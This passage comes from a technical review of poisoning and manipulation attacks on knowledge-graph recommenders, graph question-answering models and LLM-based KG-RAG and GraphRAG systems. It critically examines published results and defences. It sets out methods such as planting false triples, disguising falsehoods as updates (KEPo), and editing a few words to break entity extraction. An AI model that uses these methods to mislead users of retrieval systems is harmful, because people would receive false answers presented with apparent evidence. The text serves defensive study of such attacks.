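| Target plus random neighbours in the graph | Yes | No | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| PoisonRec | No | Yes | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| PoisonRec with the graph added | Yes | Yes | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| KGAttack | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.45 |

Attackers can do most of the damage without using the knowledge graph. Fake users who clicked on the target film and 15 random films raised the target's hit ratio from 0 to 0.46, and using feedback raised it to 0.61. KGAttack, which uses the graph, reached 0.67, but on books its advantage over PoisonRec was 0.004, or 2 users in 500. KGAttack also differs from PoisonRec in other ways, such as how it picks each item, so adding the graph to PoisonRec is a better test of the graph's effect. This changed the hit ratio by at most 0.02.

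Even KGAttack's gain on films depends on how far it searches the graph. Its hit ratio was 0.67 when it searched within two links of an item. When Chen and colleagues extended the search to three links, the ratio fell to 0.51, below the 0.61 that PoisonRec achieved without the graph. A real attacker might not know in advance which distance works best.

The graph helps more when the attacker has no feedback. Filling the profiles with the target's neighbours instead of random items raised the hit ratio for books from 0.71 to 0.86, but lowered it for films. Chen and colleagues suggest that the large number of entities in the film graph explains the drop. The average film has 298 neighbours within two links, compared with 24 for a book and 14 for a musician, so being a film's neighbour is weak evidence that an item appeals to the same users.

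These hit ratios also exaggerate how visible the targets became. Each target was ranked against only 100 randomly chosen items, so it would land in the top 20 about a fifth of the time by chance, roughly the rate for books and musicians before the attack. An item that ranks 20th in a sample of this size would rank about 700th among all 3,532 films, or about 60,000th among all 306,776 books, where few users would see it.

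### Measuring how closely two items are related

Merra, Anelli and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering shilling attacks with Katz and Exclusivity-based relatedness*, ranked the target item against the whole catalogue. They extended SAShA, a 2020 attack that chooses filler items for their similarity to the target in DBpedia, a public graph drawn from Wikipedia. The attacker picks filler items at random from the quarter of the catalogue most closely related to the target.

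SAShA measures similarity by how many facts two items share. Merra and colleagues tried two alternatives. The first, based on Katz centrality, looks at the ten shortest paths between two items:

Katz relatedness = (sum of α^length over the ten paths) / 10

With α set to 0.25, a path of two links, such as a shared director, adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the sum, and longer paths add much less.

The other measure gives more weight to unusual links. The exclusivity of a link of a given type from i to j is

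exclusivity = 1 / (links of that type leaving i + links of that type entering j − 1)

Suppose a film has one director, who has made 20 films. The link between them has an exclusivity of 1/20. If the film has three genres, one of which covers 500 films, its link to that genre has an exclusivity of 1/502. The weight of a path is 1 divided by the sum of 1/exclusivity over its links. Two such films that share the director therefore have a path of weight 1/(20 + 20) = 0.025, while two that share only the genre have a path of weight about 0.001. This fits the intuition that two Zemeckis films have more in common than two comedies. The final score also decreases with path length, as in the Katz measure.

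Merra and colleagues attacked 50 items in each of two datasets, LibraryThing (books) and Yahoo!Movies, by adding fake users amounting to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the number of real users. They tested four recommenders, none of which uses the item graph. User-kNN and Item-kNN compare users or items directly, the third uses matrix factorisation, and the fourth, NeuMF, is a neural network.

The table gives the hit ratios for lists of ten items and a budget of 1%, which is 48 fake users on LibraryThing and 40 on Yahoo!Movies. The plain attack chooses filler items at random. The paper labels the plain attack's results "No Attack", but they rise with the number of fake users, so they appear to come from an attack that doesn't use the graph. The graph-based attack had nine versions, because each of the three measures was applied to three kinds of fact.

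| Dataset and recommender | Plain attack | Graph-based attack, average of nine versions | Graph-based attack, best of nine versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibraryThing, User-kNN | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.082 |
| LibraryThing, Item-kNN | 0.289 | 0.283 | 0.292 |
| LibraryThing, matrix factorisation | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| LibraryThing, NeuMF | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Yahoo!Movies, User-kNN | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.210 |
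| Yahoo!Movies, Item-kNN | 0.326 | 0.332 | 0.355 |
| Yahoo!Movies, matrix factorisation | 0.411 | 0.421 | 0.445 |
| Yahoo!Movies, NeuMF | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.037 |

Even the plain attack, which used 48 fake users with randomly chosen filler books, put the target on 77% of the lists that matrix factorisation produced. If every item were equally likely to appear, a given item would be on about 0.4% of the lists.

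The graph adds little to the attack. The average graph-based attack was about as effective as the plain one, which uses no graph, and even the best of the nine versions usually raised the hit ratio by less than 0.04. Merra and colleagues conclude that structured knowledge generally improves attacks by a large margin, but their figures don't support this. For example, they report that the Katz measure did 10% better than shared facts, with a hit ratio of 0.3725 compared with 0.3512. The difference is 6%, and the plain attack reached 0.3624.

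An attacker would also struggle to know which version to use. On Yahoo!Movies, applying exclusivity to facts about an item's type raised the hit ratio for matrix factorisation from 0.411 to 0.445. When the attacker instead imitated the average ratings of real users, the same choice lowered it from 0.490 to 0.455, and the older measure based on shared facts worked best.

NeuMF was by far the hardest to manipulate, which Merra and colleagues attribute to its ability to learn more complex patterns. But a target item's hit ratio can't show whether a recommender is robust or just gives poor recommendations. Chen and colleagues report that KGAttack improved on earlier attacks against NeuMF in tests where the recommender was retrained on the fake profiles.

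### Needing fewer accounts and less information

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that attacks with only one fake profile can succeed. One account is much easier to create than 40, and a defender who looks for groups of similar accounts has no group to find.

In *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that requires less information. It learns general patterns of connection from other recommenders' public data, then adjusts to the target system using a small amount of that system's data. They report that it outperformed earlier attacks. Keeping most of its data private therefore protects a company less than it might expect, because its users probably behave much like other companies' users.

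Newer attacks use language models. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates users for attackers who know little about the system, and *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) applies AI agents to groups of fake profiles. Attackers may have less need for a separate item graph, since a language model can already name the directors of most well-known films.

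Attacks on recommenders also happen outside simulations. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) says that researchers have successfully attacked YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp in experiments, and that Sony, Amazon and eBay have reported suffering such attacks. These reports do not establish how many fake accounts the attackers used or how far they moved an item.

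About 14.5% of the reviews in the Yelp data used to test fraud detectors were fake, so a budget of 1% or even 5% seems plausible for a site with open registration. However, a coordinated attack on one item is harder to organise than scattered fake reviews.

### When the item graph contains false facts

Ge and colleagues tested how false facts affect recommenders by replacing the head or tail of 10%, 20%, 30% or all of the triples with a random entity. They used book ratings from DBbook2014 and a thinned-out version of MovieLens-1M, with facts from DBpedia. A quarter of the items in the test data didn't appear in the training data, which should make the facts especially useful.

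They also proposed a defence, TrustRec, which uses the graph's structure to estimate how trustworthy each triple is. A triple scores higher if its head and tail share many neighbours, belong to the same densely connected group, and have many paths between them. The weighted version multiplies each triple's training penalty by its trust score, so a triple with a penalty of 0.5 and a trust score of 0.2 contributes 0.1. The neural version feeds the trust score into a small network that learns how to use it. Both versions also give less weight to the vector e of any item whose triples have low scores.

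The table shows precision on DBbook2014, which is the percentage of the five recommended books that the user had chosen. All the recommenders except TrustRec are existing ones that use the item graph.

| Recommender | No triples altered | 10% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFKG | 2.14 | 1.86 | 1.76 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| CoFM | 2.04 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.90 |
| KTUP | 3.82 | 3.46 | 3.72 | 3.98 | 3.24 |
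| KGCN | 1.54 | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| CKE | 4.86 | 4.88 | 4.72 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| TrustRec, weighted | 5.02 | 4.96 | 4.86 | 4.76 | 4.56 |
| TrustRec, neural | 5.04 | 4.98 | 4.98 | 4.92 | 4.80 |

False facts hardly affected most of the recommenders. CKE lost only 3% of its precision when every triple was false, and KGCN's precision went up. This is more likely because these recommenders learn mainly from users' choices and get little from the facts than because they are robust. CFKG was the exception and lost 61%. It puts users, items and facts into a single graph, so false facts probably disturb the vectors that represent users' tastes.

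TrustRec had the highest precision on this dataset at every level of corruption, but there is little evidence that its trust scores were the reason. According to Ge and colleagues, the weighted version is equivalent to CKE without the trust scores. If the scores helped this version ignore false facts, its lead over CKE should grow as the graph gets worse. Instead, the lead shrank from 0.16 points on the intact graph to 0.06 with 30% of the triples altered, and CKE was ahead when all the triples were altered. Ge and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the neural version and CKE on the unaltered graphs, with p-values from 0.26 to 0.75 over five runs.

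TrustRec would probably do worse against deliberate falsehoods than against random ones. A random error might name a Norwegian village as a film's director, and the film and the village would share almost no neighbours in the graph. A dishonest seller would choose a plausible lie, such as a famous director who often works with the film's lead actor, which would score well on all three of TrustRec's tests. The seller could raise the score further by adding false facts that support the first.

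TrustRec can also give true facts low trust scores. In an example from the paper, Tom Hanks's role in *Forrest Gump* gets more support than his role in *Bridge of Spies* because the graph has more links around the first film, although both facts are true. New or unusual items have few such links, so TrustRec may discount facts about the items that need them most.

These experiments measured average precision, which, like the MRR, would hardly change if a seller falsified the facts about one book. A better test would alter the facts about a single item, retrain the recommender and measure that item's hit ratio. Ge and colleagues didn't do this. *RAG Safety* (2025) observes that most research on poisoned graphs measures the effect on KGE models, and mentions recommenders only as systems that might also suffer.

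Attacks on other kinds of item data suggest that sellers could succeed. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes several attacks that reword a product's description or subtly alter its picture so that the recommender promotes it. Sellers already control both, so they need no fake accounts.

Developers can test how much their recommender depends on its graph. *KG4RecEval* (2024) proposes randomly replacing the head, relation and tail of a growing share of the facts, up to 100%. If the recommendations are just as accurate after all the facts have been replaced, the developer could remove the graph and give attackers one less thing to alter. If accuracy falls sharply, as it did for CFKG, the developer needs to control who can edit the facts.

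### Whether the graph helps the attacker or the defender

In principle, reliable facts about an item might make its ranking harder for fake users to change, because fake clicks change the item's own vector q but not the vector e that comes from its facts. Testing this would require running the same attack on one recommender with and without its graph, which none of these studies did.

The most closely related evidence suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues also attacked KGCN, which uses the item graph, and found that graph-based attacks had a clear advantage against it, which they attribute to KGCN's use of the connections between items. When the recommender and the attacker rely on the same public facts, the attacker can predict more accurately which items the recommender will treat as related.

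A public item graph probably helps attackers more than it protects the recommender, but the help is small. A company that hid its graph or stopped using it would still be exposed to attackers who choose filler items for their fake profiles at random. It matters more how hard accounts are to create and how much a new account influences what other people see.

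## Testing question answering over a stored graph

A system that answers questions from a knowledge graph depends on the facts much more directly than most recommenders do.

### From a question to a path

Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a patient who has a sore throat. The question doesn't name the illness, so answering it takes two steps through the graph:

sore throat → (present in) → illness → (treated by) → treatment

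If the patient also has a fever, a second path leads from fever to the illness, and the illness has to fit both symptoms. Researchers call a question of this form a logical query.

A program can look for treatments for a patient with two symptoms by following the stored links. It lists the illnesses linked to each symptom, keeps those on both lists and looks up their treatments. This fails when a link it needs is missing. If one symptom is a fever and nobody has recorded that strep throat can cause it, the program discards strep throat and doesn't find penicillin.

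*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) explains how trained models get around such gaps by combining vectors. Projection takes an entity's vector and a relation and calculates where the entities at the other end of that relation should lie. Intersection merges several such results into one. In a simplified example, projection puts the illnesses that cause a sore throat near (2, 0) and those that cause a fever near (2, 2). Intersection takes the average, (2, 1), which can be close to the vector for strep throat even though one link is missing. If "treated by" adds (1, 1), the treatment should lie near (3, 2). The model then ranks all treatments by their distance from that point, so penicillin at (3, 2.2) comes well ahead of throat lozenges at (3, 0). Real models use neural networks for both operations.

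The model gives an answer even when the graph contains no complete path to it. This makes it useful on incomplete graphs, but it also means an attacker only has to move the final point closer to the wrong treatment.

### False facts and misleading evidence

Xi and colleagues classify attackers by their goal, their knowledge and their means. An attacker may want one chosen wrong answer whenever a query contains a certain pattern, or any wrong answer to certain queries. The attacker may have full, partial or no knowledge of the graph, the model and the queries. They can add false facts to the graph or influence the evidence from which someone else builds a query.

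The second route is easiest to understand in cyber-security. An analyst who finds malware on a device might ask how to stop malware that targets a particular piece of software and launches a particular kind of attack. The malware's author can change this query without editing it directly, by making the program show an additional behaviour that the analyst then includes. This route seems less plausible in medicine, where an attacker would have to control which symptoms a doctor sees.

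ROAR, an attack by Xi and colleagues, can use either route or both. The attacker has part of the graph (half of the medical facts, or 70% of the cyber-security ones) and knows the general type of model, but not its exact design or its training queries. The attacker trains a surrogate model, works out which vectors would produce the wrong answer, and looks for plausible facts or evidence that would have a similar effect.

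The tests covered a medical graph with 5.6 million facts, a cyber-security graph with about a million, and the general-knowledge graphs FB15k-237 and WN18. The table shows the percentage of targeted queries for which an answer appeared in the model's top five.

| Query | Chosen wrong answer, before | False facts | Misleading evidence | Both | Correct answer, before | False facts | Misleading evidence | Both |
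|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 5 | 55 | 63 | 71 | 98 | 72 | 22 | 6 |
| Fix for a vulnerability | 4 | 59 | 70 | 72 | 91 | 61 | 11 | 6 |
| Illness | 2 | 37 | 42 | 52 | 66 | 44 | 19 | 1 |
| Treatment | 10 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 78 | 68 | 60 | 45 |
| FB15k-237 | 0 | 62 | 73 | 88 | 67 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| WN18 | 0 | 50 | 85 | 86 | 88 | 61 | 44 | 30 |

For the medical result, Xi and colleagues report a success rate of over 0.97, which counts every query where the chosen treatment, throat lozenges, reached the top five. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of that answer was 0.71, so it came first for roughly 44% to 65% of the queries. A doctor who reads all five suggestions would often still see a better one.

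An attack can promote a wrong answer even when that answer makes no sense. In the Freebase test, the attack promoted *The Communist Manifesto* as an answer to queries about the entry "Doctor of Medicine", and the combined attack got it into the top five 88% of the time.

Misleading evidence did more damage than false facts in every test, partly because the attacker could tailor it to each query. But adding evidence also changes the question. A doctor who reports another symptom should sometimes get a different diagnosis, so part of the effect may be a reasonable response to the new evidence. The results for false facts are easier to interpret because the question stays the same. In every test, ROAR's false facts also did more damage than two attacks designed for link prediction, which don't take into account the queries in which the pattern will appear. The better of the two got throat lozenges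 into the top five for 36% of the queries, compared with 86% for ROAR's false facts.

The attack came close to its full strength with only 50 to 100 false facts and one or two pieces of misleading evidence. Adding 200 false facts sometimes worked less well because they interfered with each other. Accuracy on other queries fell by at most 5 percentage points.

The attack became much weaker when the attacker had less than about 30% of the medical graph or half of the cyber-security graph. It was also less effective when planned on a different type of model. For treatments, the combined attack then raised how often the wrong answer appeared in the top five by 59 points instead of 87.

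Queries with more separate pieces of evidence were harder to attack because each piece affects the average less. In the example with two symptoms, false facts that shift the projection from "sore throat" would move the average half as far if the doctor entered four symptoms instead. Queries with longer paths were easier to attack because small errors accumulate at each step and the evidence at the start of the path constrains the answer less.

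### How well the two countermeasures worked

Xi and colleagues first tried to filter out false facts. They scored each fact by how well its tail matches the model's projection from its head, then removed the lowest-scoring facts. When the attacker used only false facts against vulnerability queries, increasing the share removed from 10% to 30% lowered the wrong answer's top-five rate by 23 points. But removing 30% of the facts also lowered the correct answer's top-five rate on ordinary queries, from 100% to 72% for vulnerabilities and from 87% to 67% for illnesses.

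Removing 30% of the cyber-security graph is a poor trade, because it deletes about 300,000 facts to catch perhaps 100 false ones. The filter also uses essentially the same measure of fit that the attacker uses to select facts, which may help false facts pass it. The filter was less effective against the combined attack, because misleading evidence made up for the facts it removed.

The other countermeasure adds misleading evidence to training queries while keeping their correct answers, so that the model learns to ignore it. This weakened attacks that promoted one chosen answer, especially when the training queries contained more misleading evidence than the attacker used. It was much less effective against attacks that aimed for any wrong answer, and it can't stop an attacker who only adds false facts.

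These tests date from 2023 and used early models such as GQE and Query2Box. Many newer systems use a language model, which reads facts from the graph as text instead of relying only on their vectors.

### Rewording the question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from material that the system fetches for the question. KG-RAG fetches this material from an existing knowledge graph. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* tested one such system, GNN-RAG, which works in four stages:

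- Entity linking finds the graph entities that the question mentions.
- Subgraph retrieval collects facts around those entities. It uses personalised PageRank, which scores entities by how often a random walk from the starting points would reach them.
- A GNN selects candidate answers from the subgraph.
- A language model writes the final answer.

The researchers had another language model reword questions without changing their answers. Some rewordings changed the question's structure, for instance by asking about the steps in a different order. Others replaced the phrase for a relation with a synonym, such as "portrayed" for "played". This mainly tests how much the phrasing matters, since it is unclear who would reword another person's question.

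The questions came from WebQSP and the harder ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), two standard sets based on Freebase. Restructuring reduced accuracy from 52.9% to 0.7% on CWQ and from 74.3% to 0.5% on WebQSP. Synonyms reduced it to 20% on CWQ and 51% on WebQSP.

To find out where the errors arose, the researchers gave the GNN restructured questions with the original questions' subgraphs. Accuracy on CWQ was then 52.8%, almost the same as without an attack. By this measure, 52.1 of the 52.2 points lost came from building the subgraph and 0.1 from the GNN. Entity linking did not explain the loss, since the linker found a correct starting entity for 57.8% of the restructured CWQ questions, compared with 57.4% of the originals. The subgraphs built from the restructured questions contained the right answer 74% of the time, but the GNN almost never selected it.

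The GNN seems to cope with unusual wording, but rewording can't be the whole cause of the collapse in accuracy. The researchers kept the original question when a rewording failed the quality checks, which happened for about 13% of the CWQ questions. If the system had answered those at its normal rate, they alone would have given an overall accuracy of about 7%, ten times the reported figure.

A difference between the two runs more likely explains much of the loss. The run without an attack appears to have used correct starting entities supplied with the data, while the attacked run used an automatic linker. The paper gives no result for the original questions with that linker. It also reports 15.4% in another table for what looks like the same attacked setup. When the attacked runs used correct starting entities and one fixed retrieval method, accuracy on CWQ was 30% to 31% for each of five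 kinds of rewording, including a simple switch between active and passive voice. These similar results suggest that the problem was rebuilding the subgraph, regardless of how the question was worded.

A fairer comparison used MetaQA, a set of questions about films. The researchers ran original and restructured questions through the same complete system, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. Paraphrasing the relation lowered accuracy more, by up to 12 points on two-step questions. The paper attributes the system's stability to the retrieval stage used for MetaQA, which simply collects the neighbourhood of the starting entity. That may be right, but running both versions of the questions through the same system could also explain the difference.

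Entity linking can fail when a question mentions an irrelevant entity. On MetaQA, inserting one lowered the automatic linker's accuracy by 19 to 23 points and final accuracy on two-step questions by 8 points. When the correct starting entities were supplied, final accuracy fell by less than half a point. Many published tests supply these entities, so their results don't reflect linking failures.

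In the final stage, the researchers gave a language model the GNN's candidates and a predicted path of relations. On restructured CWQ questions, adding the path raised accuracy from 46% to 51% without further training. But the model could only answer questions for which the GNN had returned candidates. The GNN's reported accuracy on that subset was 24%. If this corresponds to the 24 questions it got right overall, the subset contains only about 100 questions.

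GMT-KBQA avoids subgraph retrieval by translating each question into a formal query. Reordering the question lowered its accuracy on CWQ only from 36.9% to 31.9%, but adding an irrelevant entity lowered it to 18.5%. The evidence therefore suggests that the stages that find entities and gather facts are the main sources of error, rather than the GNN. It doesn't show that rewording a question alone can make a working system fail almost completely.

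### Adding false triples to KG-RAG systems

A KG-RAG system can look up facts afresh for every question, so a false triple may affect its answers as soon as someone adds it, without any retraining. *RAG Safety* tested this on four systems:

- RoG has a language model propose paths of relations, looks them up in the graph and gives the results to the same language model.
- GCR has one language model propose answers using only paths that exist in the graph, and a general-purpose model choose among them.
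- G-retriever finds entities and relations that resemble the question and joins them into a connected subgraph.
- SubgraphRAG scores triples separately and gives the best ones to a language model.

The attacker can read and add to the graph but can't delete anything, and knows the question but not its correct answer. For each question, the attacker picks five plausible wrong answers and adds up to four triples supporting each, using only entities and relations already in the graph. This adds at most 20 false triples per question, compared with about 4,200 existing ones.

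In one example, the question is which language people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. RoG originally followed a path from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish. The attacker added triples that linked Chile to Italian and other languages, and one that gave Bachelet German nationality. RoG then answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order.

The table shows the percentage of questions for which the first answer was correct and the percentage for which the whole list of answers was exactly right. The random attack added 20 triples that linked the question's main entity to other entities chosen at random.

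| Questions and system | First answer correct, no attack | Random triples | Chosen triples | List exactly right, no attack | Random triples | Chosen triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, RoG | 80 | 77 | 48 | 46 | 41 | 9 |
| WebQSP, GCR | 79 | 78 | 69 | 44 | 44 | 35 |
| WebQSP, G-retriever | 64 | 64 | 60 | 32 | 32 | 26 |
| WebQSP, SubgraphRAG | 77 | 76 | 66 | 51 | 50 | 28 |
| CWQ, RoG | 57 | 52 | 40 | 47 | 43 | 27 |
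| CWQ, GCR | 53 | 51 | 47 | 37 | 35 | 31 |
| CWQ, SubgraphRAG | 54 | 51 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 33 |

Deliberately chosen falsehoods did much more harm than random ones, which did little, and RoG was hit especially hard. The attack added wrong answers more often than it removed right ones. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 76% of the WebQSP questions, down from 86%. But it now mixed correct answers with false ones, and a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell them apart.

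The retrieval stage offered almost no protection, fetching at least one false triple for more than 90% of the attacked questions. The language model did not always use these triples, and SubgraphRAG repeated a false answer for only about half of the CWQ questions where it had retrieved one. Adding more than four triples per wrong answer did little to strengthen the attack.

GCR probably held up better than RoG because of how it finds and proposes answers, not just because it leaves the final choice to a general-purpose language model. *RAG Safety* suggests that this model, here GPT-3.5, explains the difference. But when the researchers put GPT-3.5 into RoG, RoG's F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the list of answers, still fell by 36%, compared with 10% for GCR with the same model. RoG's score fell by 39% to 44% with GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Llama, and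 by 46% with its own specialised model.

The comparison is also unfair to RoG. Although *RAG Safety* describes the attack as black-box, the attacker planned the false paths with RoG's own language model, which anyone can download. This put the false triples where RoG was likely to retrieve them. An attack planned with GCR's components might do more damage to GCR.

In these tests, each question had its own small extract of Freebase, and the attacker added the false triples directly to it. In a full knowledge graph, those triples would compete with far more facts, and other people could notice and remove them. The attacker also has to anticipate the question, which is easier when it is a common one, such as where a company has its head office.

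The language models in these tests are now old, but newer ones don't seem to be immune. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents that query a graph database directly tend to accept altered entries as fact, though less often when the question is open-ended or they can check a second source.

### Telling false facts from missing ones

An attacker who can delete facts might make a system fail without adding false ones, and graphs are missing many facts anyway. To judge the threat, an operator needs to know how much harm missing facts and false facts each do. The main tests in *RAG Safety* kept the true facts in the graph, so the extra errors came from the false ones.

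Missing facts are harder to study. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that many benchmark questions have an answer stored directly in the graph, so a high score doesn't show that a system can work out answers from other facts. Their benchmark tests KG-RAG systems when knowledge is missing. They found that current systems have limited ability to reason from the remaining facts and often rely on what their language models have memorised. Performance varied with the design of the system.

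The effect of missing facts depends on which ones are missing. *MissDiag* (2026) found that losing facts next to the answer did the most consistent harm, while removing context around the starting entity could make no difference or even help. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) uses a demanding test that deletes 20% to 80% of the triples on the path to the correct answer, which resembles a deliberate attack more than ordinary gaps do. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* that random deletion isn't a good model of ordinary gaps either, and they instead built a dataset from real updates to the world's knowledge.

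The ROAR experiments allow a rough comparison of the harm from missing entities and from false facts within one system. Xi and colleagues removed a quarter of the vulnerabilities and illnesses from their graphs and asked about the missing ones. In the main test, the correct fix for a vulnerability was in the top five 91% of the time. The rate was 78% for missing vulnerabilities and 61% when false facts were added to the complete graph. For treatments, the rate was 78% in the main test, 70% for missing illnesses and 68% with false facts. The queries differed, so small differences mean little, but a small number of well-chosen false facts did at least as much harm as removing thousands of entities at random.

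When a fact is missing, a cautious system can report that it found no answer. But a false fact gives the system a path that seems complete, which it can then show to the user as evidence.

Tests can miss both problems if the language model has memorised the relevant facts. For example, it may have memorised that people in Chile speak Spanish, so it can fill in a missing triple or reject a false one. It can't do this for facts about a hospital's patients or a bank's customers, which it hasn't memorised. An operator should test the system on private or invented facts, and should also run the language model without the graph to see which questions it can answer from memory. Deleting the supporting facts in one run and adding false ones in another would show how much each problem affects the answers.

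## Testing question answering over a graph extracted from documents

In the KG-RAG tests, attackers wrote false triples directly into a graph. The same technique can also protect a graph's owner. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) planted false triples that cut the accuracy of systems using a stolen copy to about 5%. In GraphRAG, a language model builds the graph from documents, so an attacker can only supply text and can't be sure which facts the model will extract from it.

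### From documents to a graph

Suppose one security report states that the malware Stuxnet uses DLL injection, a way of running code inside another program. A second report states that a tool called behaviour prevention blocks DLL injection. Neither report explains how to stop Stuxnet, but GraphRAG can connect them:

- A program splits the documents into short passages, or chunks.
- A language model reads each chunk and lists the entities and relations in it, with a short description of each.
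- The program merges entries that refer to the same thing. Both reports mention DLL injection, so the graph now contains a path from Stuxnet to behaviour prevention.
- When someone asks a question, the program retrieves a relevant part of the graph, and a language model writes an answer from it.

GraphRAG is also the name of Microsoft's system, which groups closely linked entities into communities and has a language model summarise each one. Its global search answers broad questions from these summaries. Its local search starts from the entities in the question and collects their relations, along with related summaries and chunks. LightRAG, a lighter alternative, searches for entities to answer specific questions and for relations to answer broader ones. Its hybrid mode does both and adds the chunks that best match the question.

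### How extraction can weaken or strengthen a falsehood

In ordinary RAG, the language model reads the retrieved passages directly. PoisonedRAG, a standard attack, uses passages that repeat the expected question and then give a wrong answer. The repeated question helps the search find them.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, explain why such passages are less effective in GraphRAG. The language model may reword the false claim during extraction or leave it out. If it processes true and false claims together, it tends to write an accurate description. Retrieval also favours well-connected entities. If a false passage recommends "user training" against Stuxnet and no other document mentions user training, user training will have few links, and retrieval will probably favour DLL injection, which has many. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, add that hidden commands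 to the language model rarely enter the graph, because they contain no meaningful entities or relations.

However, a false relation that does enter the graph can affect many answers. For example, how to detect Stuxnet and how to stop it both depend on its use of DLL injection. If an attacker replaces that technique with another in the graph, both answers may be wrong. In Microsoft's system, the falsehood can also end up in a community summary, which the system may retrieve for other questions.

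Liang and colleagues tested the PoisonedRAG attack on about 300 questions in each of four datasets, covering geography, medicine, cyber-security and general knowledge. With five false passages per question, the attack succeeded 70% to 97% of the time on ordinary RAG and 57% to 68% of the time on LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG, so extracting a graph offered some protection.

Liang and colleagues then designed GRAGPoison, an attack for graphs. The attacker guesses which relations several questions share, adds text that asserts a false alternative, and supports it with further claims that give the false alternative more links. The researchers report success rates of up to 98%, with less false text than PoisonedRAG needs.

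### Presenting a falsehood as an update

KEPo, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses text that presents the false claim as a recent development and the true fact as out of date. Because the text mentions real entities, extraction connects it to the existing graph. Describing the true fact as out of date can also lead the language model to choose the false claim instead.

Chen and colleagues justify this with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a new text Y after reading an existing text X:

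perplexity of Y given X = p(Y | X)^(−1 / number of tokens in Y)

Here p(Y | X) is the probability that the model gives to Y given X, and tokens are words or parts of words. A two-token false claim with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 0.01^(−1/2) = 10. Suppose the attacker puts a two-token transition with a probability of 0.04 before the claim, and the claim is then almost certain to follow. The whole four-token text has a perplexity of 0.04^(−1/4), or about 2.2.

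This argument is weaker than it looks, because some of the drop in perplexity occurs only because the text is longer. The perplexity would fall to 3.2 even if the transition had a probability of only 0.01. Chen and colleagues also assume, rather than measure, that the transition is more predictable than the bare claim. Their experiments provide better evidence. In LightRAG's local search on a set of stories, KEPo succeeded 63% of the time with its invented history and 37% without it.

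The main tests used questions about pre-20th-century fiction, cancer guidelines and general knowledge (the MuSiQue dataset). The attacker added one text per question, or five when using PoisonedRAG. The table shows the average percentage of questions for which the system gave the attacker's chosen answer. CorruptRAG is a refinement of PoisonedRAG, and HippoRAG 2 is another graph-based system. Chen and colleagues used a simplified version of Microsoft's GraphRAG.

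| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40 | 54 | 54 | 72 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 11 | 19 | 11 | 32 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33 | 58 | 49 | 65 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27 | 42 | 37 | 50 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 46 | 52 | 47 | 62 |

KEPo was the most effective attack on every graph-based system, but it worked less well there than on ordinary RAG. Extraction therefore seems to weaken even an attack designed for it. The protection was greatest in global search, where a single false text has little influence on which communities the system retrieves.

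The results also suggest that Chen and colleagues overstate their claim that attacks made for ordinary RAG are ineffective against GraphRAG. CorruptRAG, which was made for ordinary RAG, did at least as well as GRAGPoison on all the graph-based systems. Chen and colleagues wrote their own versions of both attacks, so their GRAGPoison may be weaker than the original. KEPo's advantage also varied by subject. In GraphRAG's local search, KEPo succeeded on 63% of the medical questions and GRAGPoison on 29%, but on MuSiQue the rates were 83% and 80%.

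The system might have answered some of these questions wrongly even without the attack. On questions that GraphRAG's local search had answered correctly before the attack, KEPo succeeded 63% of the time, rather than 72%.

KEPo could succeed without its false text ranking above the true text. In LightRAG's local search on the medical questions, the false text ranked first only 5% of the time but was in the top ten 69% of the time, and the attack succeeded on 57% of the questions. Three standard defences each lowered KEPo's success rate by less than one percentage point: rewording the question, telling the language model to ignore commands in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious passages. They had little effect because KEPo doesn't depend on exact wording or hidden commands.

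### Changing a few words

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that edit existing documents instead of adding new ones. The untargeted attack makes it harder for the language model to match phrases that refer to the same thing. Suppose a document reads, "Sam opened an account in March. He later paid Joe." If an attacker changes "He" to "A customer", the text still reads naturally, but the language model may create a separate entity for the customer and lose the link between Sam and Joe.

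Wen and colleagues changed 60 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 in *The Little Prince*. They report that accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. An attack that replaced words with synonyms lowered accuracy only to 85% on both systems.

These percentages are based on very few questions. Wen and colleagues wrote 20 to 30 per document, and the round percentages would fit a test of 20 questions in which the number of correct answers fell from 19 to 10. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain.

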